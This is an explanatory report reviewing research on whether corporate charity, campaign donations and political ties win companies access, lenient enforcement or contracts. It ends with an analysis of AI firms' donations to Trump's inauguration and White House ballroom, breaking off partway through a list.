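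A single small grant cannot show a company's motive, so *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such grants form a pattern. It used the tax returns of 324 charitable foundations belonging to large American companies for 1998 to 2014. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to 125 recipients. The paper matched each recipient to a congressional district and added records of the issues each company lobbied on, the committees each legislator sat on, and donations by the company's PAC.

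From these they built a measure of how much a legislator mattered to a company. For each committee the legislator sat on, they counted the company's top lobbying issues that the committee handled, and then added up the counts. They used it in this equation, for each company, district and two-year Congress:

ln(1 + giving) = β × ln(1 + issues covered) + controls

The coefficient β is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which giving rises when the number of issues covered rises by 1%. Bank of America gives to charities in New York because it has many employees there, and New York's representatives often seek seats on the Financial Services Committee. In a simple comparison, this would look like influence-seeking. The strictest version therefore controls for each company's usual level of giving to each district, changes that affect all giving to a district, and changes in a company's overall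 giving. This tests whether a company gives more to a district when the district's representative becomes more useful to that company in particular.

Bertrand and colleagues looked for political motives in three ways:

| What changes | Corporate charity | PAC donations |
|---|---|---|
| A representative's committees cover 1% more of the company's issues | Up 0.04% in the district | Up 0.64% |
| A representative leaves Congress and a newcomer takes the seat | Falls, then recovers | Fall, then recover |
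| A legislator linked to a charity gains committee power over the company's issues | The charity is likelier to get a grant from that company | Not tested |

Charitable giving closely matched PAC money in the first two tests, which is the main evidence that politics drives part of the charity. Foundations have no obvious charitable reason to cut grants to a district because its representative has retired. The response was also at least 30% to 40% stronger for committee leaders than for members in general, as one would expect if companies were paying for power. It was largest for education and social services, which voters are likely to notice, and too small to detect for health, the environment and the arts.

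The third test used legislators' own financial disclosures, which list positions such as seats on charities' boards. These disclosures linked 1,087 nonprofits to 451 members of Congress. A nonprofit with a legislator on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as one without, even after accounting for its state, size and field. That comparison could still mislead, because a well-run charity may attract both legislators and donors.

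A better comparison follows the same company and charity over time, as the linked legislator changes committees and the company changes what it lobbies on. The effect remains but is much smaller. Each additional issue that the company lobbied on and the legislator's committees handled raised the charity's chance of a grant from the company by about 3.5%. The chance that a given company would fund a given charity in a year was only about 0.4%, so this amounts to between one and two extra grants a year for every 10,000 such pairs. The result was not statistically significant in every version of the test.

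The findings are consistent with companies using a small part of their charitable giving to please useful legislators. Most grants were apparently unrelated to committees.

### How the 6.3% estimate works

Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3% of corporate charity is politically motivated. They compare how strongly charity and PAC donations respond to committee assignments, and assume that PAC donations are entirely political. If political charity responds to a committee assignment as strongly as PAC money does, and other charity does not respond at all, the political share is the ratio of the two elasticities:

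0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 0.063, or 6.3%

If a company gives $100,000 to charities in a district, and the committees of the district's representative come to cover 1% more of the company's issues, the company's giving there rises by $40. If only political gifts respond, and they rise by 0.637%, then about $6,300 of the original $100,000 was political, since 0.637% of $6,300 is about $40.

Statistical uncertainty alone puts the share anywhere from 2.7% to 10.4%, and looser controls raise the estimate to 15.9%. The estimate also assumes that committee assignments affect both kinds of giving equally, which may be wrong. If a committee seat makes PAC donations twice as useful but has only half that effect on charity, the true share is 12.6%. If the effect on charity is larger than the effect on PAC donations, the share is below 6.3%.

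If 6.3% of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 was political, the political share would be $1.13 billion, which is about 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year and 35% of spending on federal lobbying. But only about $5.5 billion of the $18 billion passed through foundations like those in the data, and 6.3% of that is about $350 million. Companies do not have to name the recipients of their direct gifts, so the rest could be more or less political than foundation grants. Bertrand and colleagues suspect it is more political, because a company hoping to please a legislator quietly would avoid using its foundation.

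The estimate concerns what companies wanted from their grants. Bertrand and colleagues did not measure whether legislators noticed the grants, changed a vote or gave the companies anything else in return, so even very large grants may have gained the companies little.

### Grants and comments to regulators

In a later project, the same economists and Brad Hackinen studied whether government responds to corporate gifts. When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and discuss the important ones when it issues the final version. Officials may give more weight to a view shared by a company and an apparently independent nonprofit. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) tests whether corporate grants create some of that agreement. The published version uses data on federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016.

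Nonprofits became two to four times as likely to comment on a proposed rule shortly after receiving a company's donation, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The intersection of corporate philanthropy and private sector lobbying* (2019). The researchers explained in ProMarket that they compared the same company and nonprofit in years with and without a grant. A shared ideology or speciality would be present in both kinds of year, so it cannot easily explain the result. However, a company and a nonprofit may start working on a new subject together, leading to both the grant and the comments.

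The researchers then used software to compare the wording of the comments. The Gazette reported that a company's comment resembled its grantee's more closely than two randomly chosen comments on the same rule resembled each other. Bertrand and colleagues also checked whether companies and grantees were using similar words to argue opposite positions, and found that this did not explain the resemblance.

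Finally, they compared companies' comments with the text in which agencies discussed their final rules. The agency's wording was more similar to a company's comment when the company's recent grantees had also commented. This is some of the best evidence that gifts to third parties affect government decisions, but similar wording does not show that the rule favoured the company. An agency may discuss a company's argument at length because a nonprofit repeated it, and then reject it. Companies may also mobilise their grantees on the rules where the companies have the strongest case.

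A company's grant can influence a nonprofit's comments to officials even if the nonprofit is not following orders. The Gazette's report on the research quoted the director of the Asian Pacific Islander American Scholarship Fund as saying "no one leveraged me or anything". A grant can pay for the staff time needed to write a comment, or make a nonprofit more willing to listen to the company's position. In every case, the official reading the comment does not know that the company recently gave the nonprofit money.

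In the 2010s, nonprofits funded by Coca-Cola and PepsiCo spoke out against taxes and other restrictions on sugary drinks, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The grants may have helped the companies in some places, but Berkeley and Philadelphia both adopted soda taxes during the decade, so the Review's claim that the campaigns for such measures fizzled is too sweeping.

### Donors and meetings in Congress

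Access is easier to test than influence, because a researcher can request a meeting and see who attends. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported the first randomised experiment on whether donors get more access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told to expect donors.

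The same organisation sent both groups of offices requests about the same subject, and only the description of the visitors differed. Random assignment rules out existing differences between the offices as an explanation for the result, a problem in almost every other study of political money. The experiment therefore shows that being a donor improves access, at least for that kind of visitor. It did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

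The donors had given to campaigns, and legislators always need money for the next one. A company that has sponsored a reception or a building may get a weaker response, because its gift does not help the legislator win. The response could also be stronger if the official cares more about the project than an ordinary candidate would about another cheque.

### What tobacco companies got from sponsorship

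Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal documents, which give evidence of why they made gifts, something outsiders usually have to guess. Laura Tesler and Ruth Malone used these documents in *Corporate Philanthropy, Lobbying, and Public Health Policy* (2008) and found that Philip Morris explicitly linked its charity to its work on government affairs and gave to causes that legislators favoured. In *African American Leadership Groups* (2002), Valerie Yerger and Malone found that cigarette makers had built ties with nearly every African American leadership organisation in the country, partly to gain allies who would defend the industry's policy positions.

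These documents show motive far more clearly than the committee data can, but they are weaker evidence of results. Tesler and Malone concluded that the giving improved Philip Morris's image among policymakers. This may have made it easier for the company to get a hearing, but it doesn't show that any votes changed. The staff who ran these programmes also had a reason to tell their superiors that the money was working. And because the companies were lobbying and making campaign donations at the same time, nobody can isolate the effect of the sponsorships.

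Philip Morris was a leading supporter of New York City's museums, theatres and dance companies. In 1994, when the City Council was considering a broad ban on smoking in public places, the company asked arts groups it had funded to tell council members what losing its support would mean. The council passed the restrictions anyway, with an exemption for small restaurants. There is no good evidence that the arts groups secured the exemption, since restaurant owners had also lobbied on their own behalf.

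The tobacco industry delayed regulation for a long time, but this is a poor measure of what sponsorship can do, because the industry had many other sources of influence, including jobs in tobacco-growing states and millions of customers who voted. Governments still took the risk of industry influence seriously enough to write a treaty that requires them to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

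### Studies that find small or no returns

Research on campaign donations has often found that they change little. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). About three-quarters of the results showed no statistically significant effect or an effect against the donor's interests. A legislator's party, voters and own beliefs predicted votes much better than donations did. The title refers to the old puzzle of why companies don't spend far more on donations if a few thousand dollars can buy policies worth billions.

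*When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) describes how Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether donations buy companies valuable favours. If they do, investors should bid up a company's shares when a candidate it supported wins. Simply comparing companies that backed winners with those that backed losers would mislead, because larger and more successful companies tend to back winners. The researchers therefore looked at very close elections, where the result is nearly random and so has little to do with which companies donated.

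Researchers studied nearly 150,000 donations from corporate PACs and 18,744 races for Congress, governorships and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010. When a candidate a company supported won, its share price rose by an average of 0.05%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Close races rarely involve the most powerful legislators, who tend to win comfortably, so the researchers also tracked betting odds during 119 Senate races. Companies' share prices did not respond noticeably when their candidates' chances improved.

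The result seriously weakens the claim that companies routinely buy large favours with campaign money. Selection effects are unlikely to explain it, and the test should capture any benefit that investors expected, including better access and a legislator who simply agreed with the company. The researchers had expected to find that donations benefited companies.

The study does not rule out small favours, however. Its estimate of 0.05% equals $500,000 for the median company in the data, which was worth about $1 billion and spent only $3,750 on donations in an election cycle. If that estimate were exactly right, each dollar donated would have brought back about $130, but the study still could not have told the gain apart from ordinary movements in share prices.

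### How both sets of findings can be true

The studies that find strong effects mostly measure an early step, such as who gets a meeting or which nonprofit comments on a rule. The studies that find weak ones measure votes or the value of a whole company, where a large early effect can become too small to detect. In a hypothetical case, a donation raises the chance of a meeting with a senior official from 5% to 15%, which is in line with the experiment on access, and one such meeting in 20 changes a decision worth $100 million to the company. The donation then raises the chance of a favourable decision by half a percentage point, which is worth $500,000 on average. That is far more than a donation of a few thousand dollars, but only 0.05% of the value of a $1 billion company, which the share-price study could not detect.

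A company whose candidate narrowly loses an election can also make up for the loss by giving to charities the winner cares about. Bertrand and colleagues found that corporate foundations reduce their grants to a district when its representative leaves and rebuild them as the successor gains rank. Investors therefore have little reason to sell the company's shares the morning after the election, even if they think good relations with legislators are valuable.

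Gifts are also likely to matter more for obscure decisions than for well-publicised ones. On a prominent vote, a legislator has to answer to voters and the party, and several rich interests on each side may be giving. Fewer people comment on a technical clause in a federal rule, so a single nonprofit's comment can change the apparent balance of opinion. Studies of recorded votes mostly cover prominent decisions, and *Hall of Mirrors* covers federal rulemaking. Neither captures favours such as leaving something out of a bill or never holding a hearing.

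When gifts protect a company, the benefit is especially hard to see in share prices. If every large company gives and none suffers, no company's shares rise, even though one that stopped giving might be worse off. The Munich students who kept their token lost sales they would have made if there had been no gifts. But shares would also fail to rise if the payments were pointless and companies kept making them out of caution, so the absence of a return is not evidence of protection.

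The reassuring results also come from studies of small gifts, so they may not hold for large ones. A PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, and most of the companies in the share-price study spent less than that in total. There is no comparable study of gifts as large as Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom. In the student experiment, larger gifts had less effect, but the largest was six tokens, and no participant had the power to grant an export licence.

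## How political ties have affected enforcement in other industries

Political ties may affect enforcement more than lawmaking, because a single official can decide not to inspect a plant or open a case, while changing a law takes the votes of many legislators. Their effect on enforcement is also harder to detect, since an agency that takes no action against a company seldom publishes its reasons.

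### How a tie could soften enforcement

American agencies have wide discretion over whom they pursue. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) quotes a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that an agency must assess whether its resources are "best spent on this violation or another". At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), staff inspect plants, investigate possible violations and recommend a response. The agency's head can fine the company or refer a serious case to the Justice Department, which may take it to court. Even after a company is fined, the EPA can choose whether to collect the money.

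A tie could help the company at any of these stages, but outsiders can observe only some of them.

| Route | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inspections | The number of inspections, if the agency publishes it | Why inspectors went elsewhere |
| Cases not opened | A warning sign, such as corrected accounts, with no case after it | Misconduct that gave no public warning sign |
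| Smaller penalties | The final amount | What staff first proposed |
| Delay | Filing and decision dates | Whether the case was hard or the agency was stalling |
| Settlement on better terms | The signed terms, in most cases | What the agency could have won by holding out |

Agencies care about a company's allies in Congress because Congress sets their budgets and can call their leaders to hearings. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, recalled that committee members pressed him "by telephone calls, by letters, by congressional hearings" and threatened the agency's funding (cited in Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*). Often no direct pressure is needed, because officials who know that a company has powerful allies may expect trouble and choose an easier target.

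### Whether donors simply offend less

A company may face few enforcement cases because it has political connections or because it follows the rules. Large companies are more likely to have PACs, but they are also more likely to have compliance departments and good lawyers, so simply comparing donors with other companies is of little use for measuring the effect of political ties.

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, compared the inspection records of 63 privately operated American nuclear plants with their parent companies' political spending. They found that large donors complied less than small ones, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored them less, so good behaviour doesn't seem to explain the lighter monitoring. They argue that companies spend partly to show the regulator that they are willing to fight its decisions politically, and that the regulator responds by watching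 them less. The sample is small, though, and plants with the same owner share its political spending, so there were fewer than 63 independent cases.

Research on the SEC also suggests that misconduct leads to giving. *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the SEC more likely to pursue chief executives personally, they almost doubled their political contributions during periods of misconduct at their companies. Among companies the SEC targeted, chief executives who gave more were less likely to be sued.

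Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* uses SEC investigation records, some of them obtained through a public records request. About half of the investigations involved companies that lobbied and about a quarter involved companies with active PACs, more than double the rates among companies in general. Company size must explain some of that gap, since large companies attract more scrutiny and lobby more. But Steel also followed companies over time and found that their lobbying spending rose by about 32% when the SEC investigated them. The evidence that their PAC donations increased was weaker.

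If companies spend more on politics when they are in trouble with regulators, the biggest spenders will have the most cases, and a simple comparison will make the spending look useless or even harmful. A study that still finds lighter enforcement for donors is harder to dismiss.

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC prosecution and received lower penalties when prosecuted. To compare companies with similar problems, she studied those that had corrected their published accounts, a common trigger for an SEC investigation. Her data covered more than 7,300 corrections between 1996 and 2006, according to International Business Times. Companies that had increased their PAC donations by $1 million over five years were half as likely to face prosecution.

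A million dollars is far more than most companies give. Contributors gave an average of $155,106 over five years, according to extracts from the paper posted by a reader, SmashStack (2017). If the effect scales smoothly, an extra $155,000 would lower the chance of prosecution by about 10%. For example, if the SEC would otherwise have prosecuted ten of every 100 companies that corrected their accounts, it would instead prosecute nine.

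Every company in the comparison had corrected its accounts, so all had made errors, but these may have ranged from clerical slips to fraud. If connected companies made milder errors, the SEC was right to leave more of them alone. Jobs are another possible explanation, because politicians may protect a big employer whether or not it donates. Heese (2013), in *Government Preferences, SEC’s Enforcement Actions and Firms’ Accounting Violations*, found that the SEC acted less often against labour-intensive companies, especially in election years, even after adjusting for the quality of their accounts.

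Correia also found that donations reduced the risk of enforcement more when they went to politicians in a strong position to pressure the SEC. Neither explanation accounts for this, because milder errors or a large workforce should have helped a company equally, whichever politicians it had supported.

### Pollution fines after close elections

Heitz and her co-authors dealt with the problem by using close elections, as the study of donors' share prices had. They studied how the EPA enforced the Clean Air Act, using 4,805 yearly observations of listed American companies and political data from 1980 to 2010. They compared companies whose congressional candidates had won by less than five percentage points with companies whose candidates had lost by less than five. The two groups should have been equally inclined to pollute.

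Heitz and colleagues also compared each company with itself in other years and checked air pollution data. Companies whose candidates had won emitted no less than the others, and the EPA investigated them just as often, but they received fewer penalties and paid smaller fines. The leniency therefore seems to have come after the investigation began, when officials decided how to respond to their findings. The effect was larger when the politician had more power over the agency, such as through a relevant committee, and when the company mattered more to the politician, for example because it was based in the same state.

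The main estimate is easier to judge for a single company. Suppose it backs three candidates in close races, and two of them win instead of one. The share of its candidates who won rises from one-third to two-thirds, which is about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values are spread. Heitz and colleagues estimate the effect on the logarithm of the following year's fines:

change in ln(1 + fines) = −0.1387 × 1/3 = −0.046

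That is a reduction of about 4.5%. The average company in the data incurred $776,953 in penalties a year, so it would save about $35,000. If all three candidates won instead of none, it would save about 13%, or $101,000.

These dollar amounts are rough. In most years most companies paid nothing, while a few paid enormous sums, so few companies resemble the average. Adding one to each fine before taking the logarithm is a common way to handle zeros, but the resulting percentage then depends on whether fines are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. The number of penalties offers a check. The average company received 0.235 penalties a year, and one more winning candidate out of three would reduce that by roughly 0.0085, or 3.6%, which is about one fewer penalty every 120 years.

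The benefit is real but far too small to have shown up in the share-price study that Kellogg Insight described.

All the companies in Heitz and colleagues' study had donated, so it measures the value of having backed a winner, not of having given at all. Some of the gap could come from harsher treatment of companies that funded the winner's opponent, rather than leniency towards companies that backed the winner. The study cannot separate the two, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether it can safely refuse a request for money.

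### Reviews that the agency cannot skip

Most enforcement research has trouble accounting for cases that an agency never opened. Merger review largely avoids this problem, because US law requires companies to notify the government of any merger above a certain size. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission then reviews it. Mehta and colleagues studied 1,013 of these reviews from 1998 to 2010.

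A company counted as connected if its headquarters were in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee both agencies. The connection was stronger the longer the member had served, and it did not require a donation.

For mergers likely to reduce competition, a buyer whose representation was one standard deviation more senior was 12.1% more likely to get early clearance. Its review was also 4.2% shorter, or 5.8 days less than the average of 139. But the agencies tried to block only six of the 1,013 mergers and attached conditions to 48. The rest split almost evenly between early and later clearance. The estimate mostly reflects how quickly and easily the agencies approved mergers, because they tried to block too few to show whether a tie can keep a merger from being blocked.

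Mehta and colleagues accounted for the size of the deal, the companies' combined market share and how concentrated the industry was, because connected companies might have proposed less harmful mergers. They also examined what happened when committee members left for reasons unrelated to the companies, and again found evidence of influence. Representation by powerful members of unrelated committees had no detectable effect, so the benefit did not come from being in an important politician's state.

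Takeover targets with powerful representation tended to face shorter reviews and fewer obstacles when they welcomed the deal, but longer reviews and more obstacles when they were resisting a hostile bid. These results are even harder to explain by good behaviour, because the agencies' conduct matched what the connected company wanted in both situations.

Money seems to be part of how political connections affect merger reviews. Buyers' lobbying rose by 46% and their political contributions by 10.5% from the year before the merger to the year of the merger, and both were associated with better outcomes. *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020), the published version, also concludes that connected companies got relatively favourable reviews. The data leave out companies that abandoned a merger before the review ended, perhaps because officials had privately signalled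 that they would oppose it. If connected companies received fewer such signals, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

### Contracts and the independence of agencies

A government also has to enforce its contracts, by checking suppliers' work and holding them to their prices and deadlines. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin studied 82,771 federal contracts, worth $1 trillion, that 931 companies won between 2001 and 2010 (*Political Influence and Government Investment*, 2016). They too used close elections, subtracting the number of a company's candidates who lost from the number who won. The table shows the effect of one more net winner, for ordinary contracts and for those under the 2009 economic stimulus.

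| Outcome for the company | Ordinary contracts | Stimulus contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a contract | 2.0% more likely | 3.8% more likely |
| Amount | $11.7 million more | $19.7 million more |
| Weak or no monitoring | 2.1% more likely | 4.7% more likely to lack monitoring or incentives |

The average contract was worth only $4 million at signing, so the $11.7 million probably refers to a company's contracts taken together. After signing, connected companies were also 2.7% more likely to get a later deadline and 1.9% more likely to have the contract amount raised, which can turn a low opening price into a higher one without a new competition.

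Donations had similar effects when the company had no operations in the politician's state or district, so local politics does not explain the results. The effects were about three to seven times larger when the politician sat on one of the main spending committees. Among connected companies with contracts, those with looser monitoring and incentives later performed worse and produced fewer patents.

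The larger effects for stimulus contracts suggest that ties matter more when officials have to spend quickly. *Companies see up to 700% return on political investments*, from the University of Cincinnati, reports a similar pattern in pandemic relief. Adam Olson and his co-authors found that companies sometimes received more than $7 in relief for each dollar their PACs had given. The sums were modest because PACs do not give much.

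An older study of 367 companies with PACs found a bigger return. An extra $201,220 in contributions was associated with 107 more contracts and about $5.3 million in revenue, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Influence of corporate campaign contributions in government contract award decisions*. But the study did not use close elections to rule out other causes, and companies that depend on government contracts have more reason to donate in the first place. A company's past dealings with the agency predicted its success better than its donations did.

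In *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022) explain how a donation can affect the decisions of an official who has never met the donor. They assume that the politician wants to reward the donor and that honest officials stand in the way, whereas theories of government purchasing often assume that honest politicians must stop officials from favouring friends. The politician can get a tender written so narrowly that only the donor qualifies, press the officials who score the bids, or have the finished work checked leniently. All three are easier when the politician has more control over the officials.

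Political pressure on an agency can be politely worded. Fazekas and colleagues relay an account in which a bidder asks its senator for help and the agency then gets a letter that reads, "we want to make sure you give them all the fair treatment".

The study tested the theory on federal contracts from 2004 to 2015, using political donations by the suppliers' employees. It combined seven warning signs, such as a tender without open competition, into an index of the risk of favouritism. To avoid comparing very different purchases, it compared contracts that the same agency had awarded in the same state, for the same type of product and during the same Congress.

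Raising donations from $10,000 to $5 million increased the risk by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the index is roughly bell-shaped, this would move a contract from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. In the agencies with the least protection from politics, the same increase in donations added another third of a standard deviation, which would move the contract to about the 72nd percentile. Donations to the president's party accounted for most of the effect, and donations to the opposition had less effect.

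These warning signs can appear without favouritism. An agency may skip competition because only one company makes what it needs, and that company may also have many well-paid employees who donate. Fazekas and colleagues partly address this by using a rule that brings political appointees into the process when contracts exceed certain values. Donors' contracts showed comparatively more warning signs when an appointee was involved. Crossing an administrative threshold does not make a supplier more specialised, so the appointees' involvement is a better explanation.

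### Access to the White House and inaugural gifts

These studies mostly concern members of Congress, whereas AI firms have given mainly to the president's projects. The finance professors Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang studied corporate executives' visits to the Obama White House. Shares in the executives' companies rose more than normal after the meetings, according to Reason's *Access to Obama White House Brought Companies Better Stock Performance, Study Shows*. The companies also received more government contracts and were more likely to get regulatory relief.

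The meetings may not have caused these gains. An executive may visit the White House because the company is already close to winning a contract, or because officials want to announce good news together. Brown and Huang also found that shares of companies with access to the Obama administration underperformed after Trump won in 2016, which would make sense if investors valued that access and expected it to end. But investors could also have sold because they expected Trump's policies to suit the companies less well than Obama's had.

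The study concerns meetings, not gifts. The experiment with congressional offices showed that donors get more meetings, but combining the two results requires assuming that a meeting obtained through a gift is as useful as one that officials wanted anyway. That assumption may be wrong, because officials have a reason to act on what they hear at a meeting they called themselves but may forget what a donor told them at a reception.

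There appears to be no controlled study of how inaugural donations affect enforcement; existing work consists of tallies. Public Citizen's *Trump’s Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations* counted 58 corporate donors that faced at least 88 federal investigations or enforcement lawsuits when Trump took office in 2025. By the time it was published, the government had dismissed or withdrawn cases against 11 of the companies and halted cases against six.

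If the two groups do not overlap, 17 of the 58 donors, or 29%, had already received some relief. Public Citizen did not calculate the share of similar companies that got relief without donating, so it is unclear whether 29% is high or low. New administrations often drop some of their predecessors' cases. If this one dropped a whole category of cases as a matter of policy, the donors in that category would have benefited along with everyone else in it.

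Inaugural gifts are also hard to study with the methods that worked for PAC money. Only winners hold inaugurations, so researchers can't compare companies that gave to a narrow winner's inauguration with similar companies that gave to a narrow loser's. Many of the largest gifts are exactly $1 million, which makes it hard to test whether bigger gifts bring better treatment. A researcher could instead compare how cases ended for donors and non-donors that had the same kind of case pending before the same agency on inauguration day. Even then, donors might have done better because they were the companies with the best prospects of a deal.

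### From PAC money to institutional gifts

The main reason to expect stronger effects from gifts to a president's projects is that the president has more direct control over enforcement than legislators do. Legislators can threaten an agency's budget or complain at a hearing, but the president appoints department heads and can dismiss them. Nvidia's export licences come from the Commerce Department, an executive department under the president's direct control, and Fazekas and colleagues found the largest effects in departments of that kind.

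Most of the data are also old. The data on pollution fines, merger reviews and ordinary contracts end in 2010, and Fazekas and colleagues' data end in 2015. Presidents then had less control over independent regulators such as the SEC. In February 2025 Trump ordered most of these regulators to submit their significant rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. If the regulators' independence used to limit favouritism, the older estimates probably understate how much a tie to the president can help a firm now.

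Closer political control can also weaken enforcement for everyone. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the administration's approach to nuclear regulation could "take talent and resources away from oversight and inspections", in a quotation published by the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group. Fewer inspections would benefit plant owners equally, whether or not they had donated, so a comparison of donors with non-donors would find no effect even if the donors had helped persuade the president to cut inspections.

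Gifts to presidential projects are much larger than PAC donations, but the benefit probably does not grow in proportion. Fazekas and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in donations raised the risk of favouritism by about 0.09 standard deviations. At that rate, giving $25 million, as Nvidia did for the ballroom, instead of the $1 million it gave the inauguration would raise the risk by about an eighth of a standard deviation. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate applies to employees' campaign donations, up to a limit of $5 million, rather than to company gifts.

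The hope of future money may be a weaker motive for a second-term president than for legislators, because he has no further election to finance and a ballroom needs to be paid for only once. This reasoning applies less to a company like Meta, which has given to several of Trump's projects and could be asked to support another.

AI firms also face different kinds of enforcement. The pollution study averages over many routine fines that few people outside the companies noticed, whereas an antitrust case against Google or Meta gets heavy press coverage and a judge decides much of it. Publicity may discourage favours but does not seem to rule them out, since ties in the merger study had the most effect on deals likely to get the closest scrutiny.

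None of the studies covers export licences, which may be the most valuable government decisions that any AI donor seeks. The Commerce Department generally keeps individual applications confidential, so outside researchers cannot compare refusal rates or waiting times between chipmakers that donated and those that did not.

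## What the record of AI donors shows so far

The Commerce Department keeps licence applications confidential, but plenty of other evidence about AI donors is public, including lists of federal cases, contract totals, court rulings and, since December 2026, sworn testimony by Nvidia's chief executive. The Washington Post found no proven link between ballroom pledges and favourable decisions. It did find donors who had benefited from regulatory decisions, contracts and, in one case, a pardon for a relative, according to an extract quoted in *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump’s Ballroom* (Gruber, 2026).

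### Inaugural donors with federal cases

Public Citizen found 58 inaugural donors facing federal cases, and 17 of them (29%) had received some relief by spring 2025. The 17 appear to include Google, although the Justice Department withdrew only one part of the remedy it wanted and continued the case.

Most of this relief came in fields where the administration was retreating in general.

| Field | Donors that got relief | Wider policy |
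|---|---|---|
| Consumer finance | Bank of America, Capital One, JPMorgan, Meta, Walmart | Freeze on all cases at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Cryptocurrency | Coinbase, Consensys, Ripple, Robinhood, Yuga Labs | Friendlier regulation of the whole industry |
| Foreign bribery | Cognizant, Ericsson, Pfizer, Toyota | Trump's order halting enforcement |
| Civil rights | CoreCivic | Justice Department freeze on such cases |
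| Other | GEO Group, Google | None listed |

In 15 of the 17 cases, a company that had given nothing might well have got the same relief. But crypto companies gave heavily, and their money may have helped bring about the friendlier policy, which benefited crypto companies whether or not they gave.

Judging whether giving helped requires the rate of relief among non-donors, which is missing. As an invented example, suppose Public Citizen's enforcement tracker held 400 companies that had not given, and 80 of them (20%) had got relief. At that rate, about 12 of the 58 donors would have got relief anyway, and giving might explain the other five. That would be suggestive but not conclusive, because chance alone commonly moves a count of this size by three in either direction. If the real rate for non-donors were near 29%, matching the donors' rate, there would be no gap to explain. Even a clear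 gap could be a selection effect, because the donors may have been the companies with the best prospects of a deal.

In the meantime, comparing gifts by size offers a rough check. Nine of the 32 companies that gave $1 million or more got relief (28%), compared with just under a third of those that gave less. Companies that gave more were not more likely to get relief, which counts against the idea that they could buy favorable decisions with larger gifts. The result is compatible with gifts of any size helping equally, or with gifts having no effect.

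Seven of the 58 were AI firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI (through Sam Altman's personal gift) and Scale AI. Two of them got partial relief. Meta benefited from the freeze at the consumer bureau while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took it to trial in a much bigger antitrust case. Amazon had matters open with six agencies, and Public Citizen listed no relief in any of them. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle one of these matters, the FTC's suit over how it signed customers up for Prime.

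### Why the ballroom count is less useful

Public Citizen also found that 16 of 27 corporate ballroom donors, or 59%, were facing federal enforcement, had seen the administration suspend it, or both. The count is good evidence that donors had a lot at stake, but it cannot show whether giving helped, because it would be the same whether the administration had dropped every case against the 16 or pursued them all to the end.

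By a rough count from the group's list of cases, at least five donors (Coinbase, Meta, Microsoft, Ripple and T-Mobile) had a case or investigation end under Trump, and three of those five still faced others. Eight donors, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, had only open matters. Two of the eight, NextEra Energy and Union Pacific, are on the list because they proposed mergers that the government has to review. The status of the remaining three donors is unclear.

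### Contracts before and after the gifts

Fourteen of the 27 donors received more than $50 billion in new or increased contracts in the six months after demolition of the East Wing began. Lockheed Martin accounts for 87% of that. Jon Golinger of Public Citizen acknowledged that Lockheed would probably have won large contracts without the ballroom, but argued that the public can no longer tell whether it would have (Gioino, 2026, *Lockheed, Palantir, and Amazon helped fund Trump’s White House ballroom*).

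A company's contract total is more informative when compared with its own past than when taken alone. Public Citizen published five-year contract totals for the same donors in November 2025, so the following six months can be compared with an average six months before.

| Ballroom donor | Average six months, previous five years | Six months to late May 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $233 million | $1,032 million | 4.4 |
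| Amazon | $63 million | $256 million | 4.0 |
| Google | $6.7 million | $16.4 million | 2.5 |
| Microsoft | $230 million | $319 million | 1.4 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton (consulting) | $7,960 million | $4,200 million | 0.5 |

All four AI firms sold more to federal agencies than before, but their gifts may not be the reason. Agencies were buying more AI and cloud services overall, a five-year average understates a growing company's recent sales, and one large order can make up most of a six-month total. Larger gifts also didn't consistently go with larger increases. Microsoft gave twice as much as Amazon, but its contracts grew far less, and Booz Allen's contracts fell by half even though it gave. Nvidia gave the most and had no new contracts on the list, though it was never seeking federal contracts. A better test would compare these ratios with those of rival sellers that gave nothing.

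Salesforce's gifts were unusually close in time to a large award. Tech Oversight Project, summarising the Post's findings, gives this order of events:

1. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, committed $1 million of his own money.
2. Salesforce committed $1 million.
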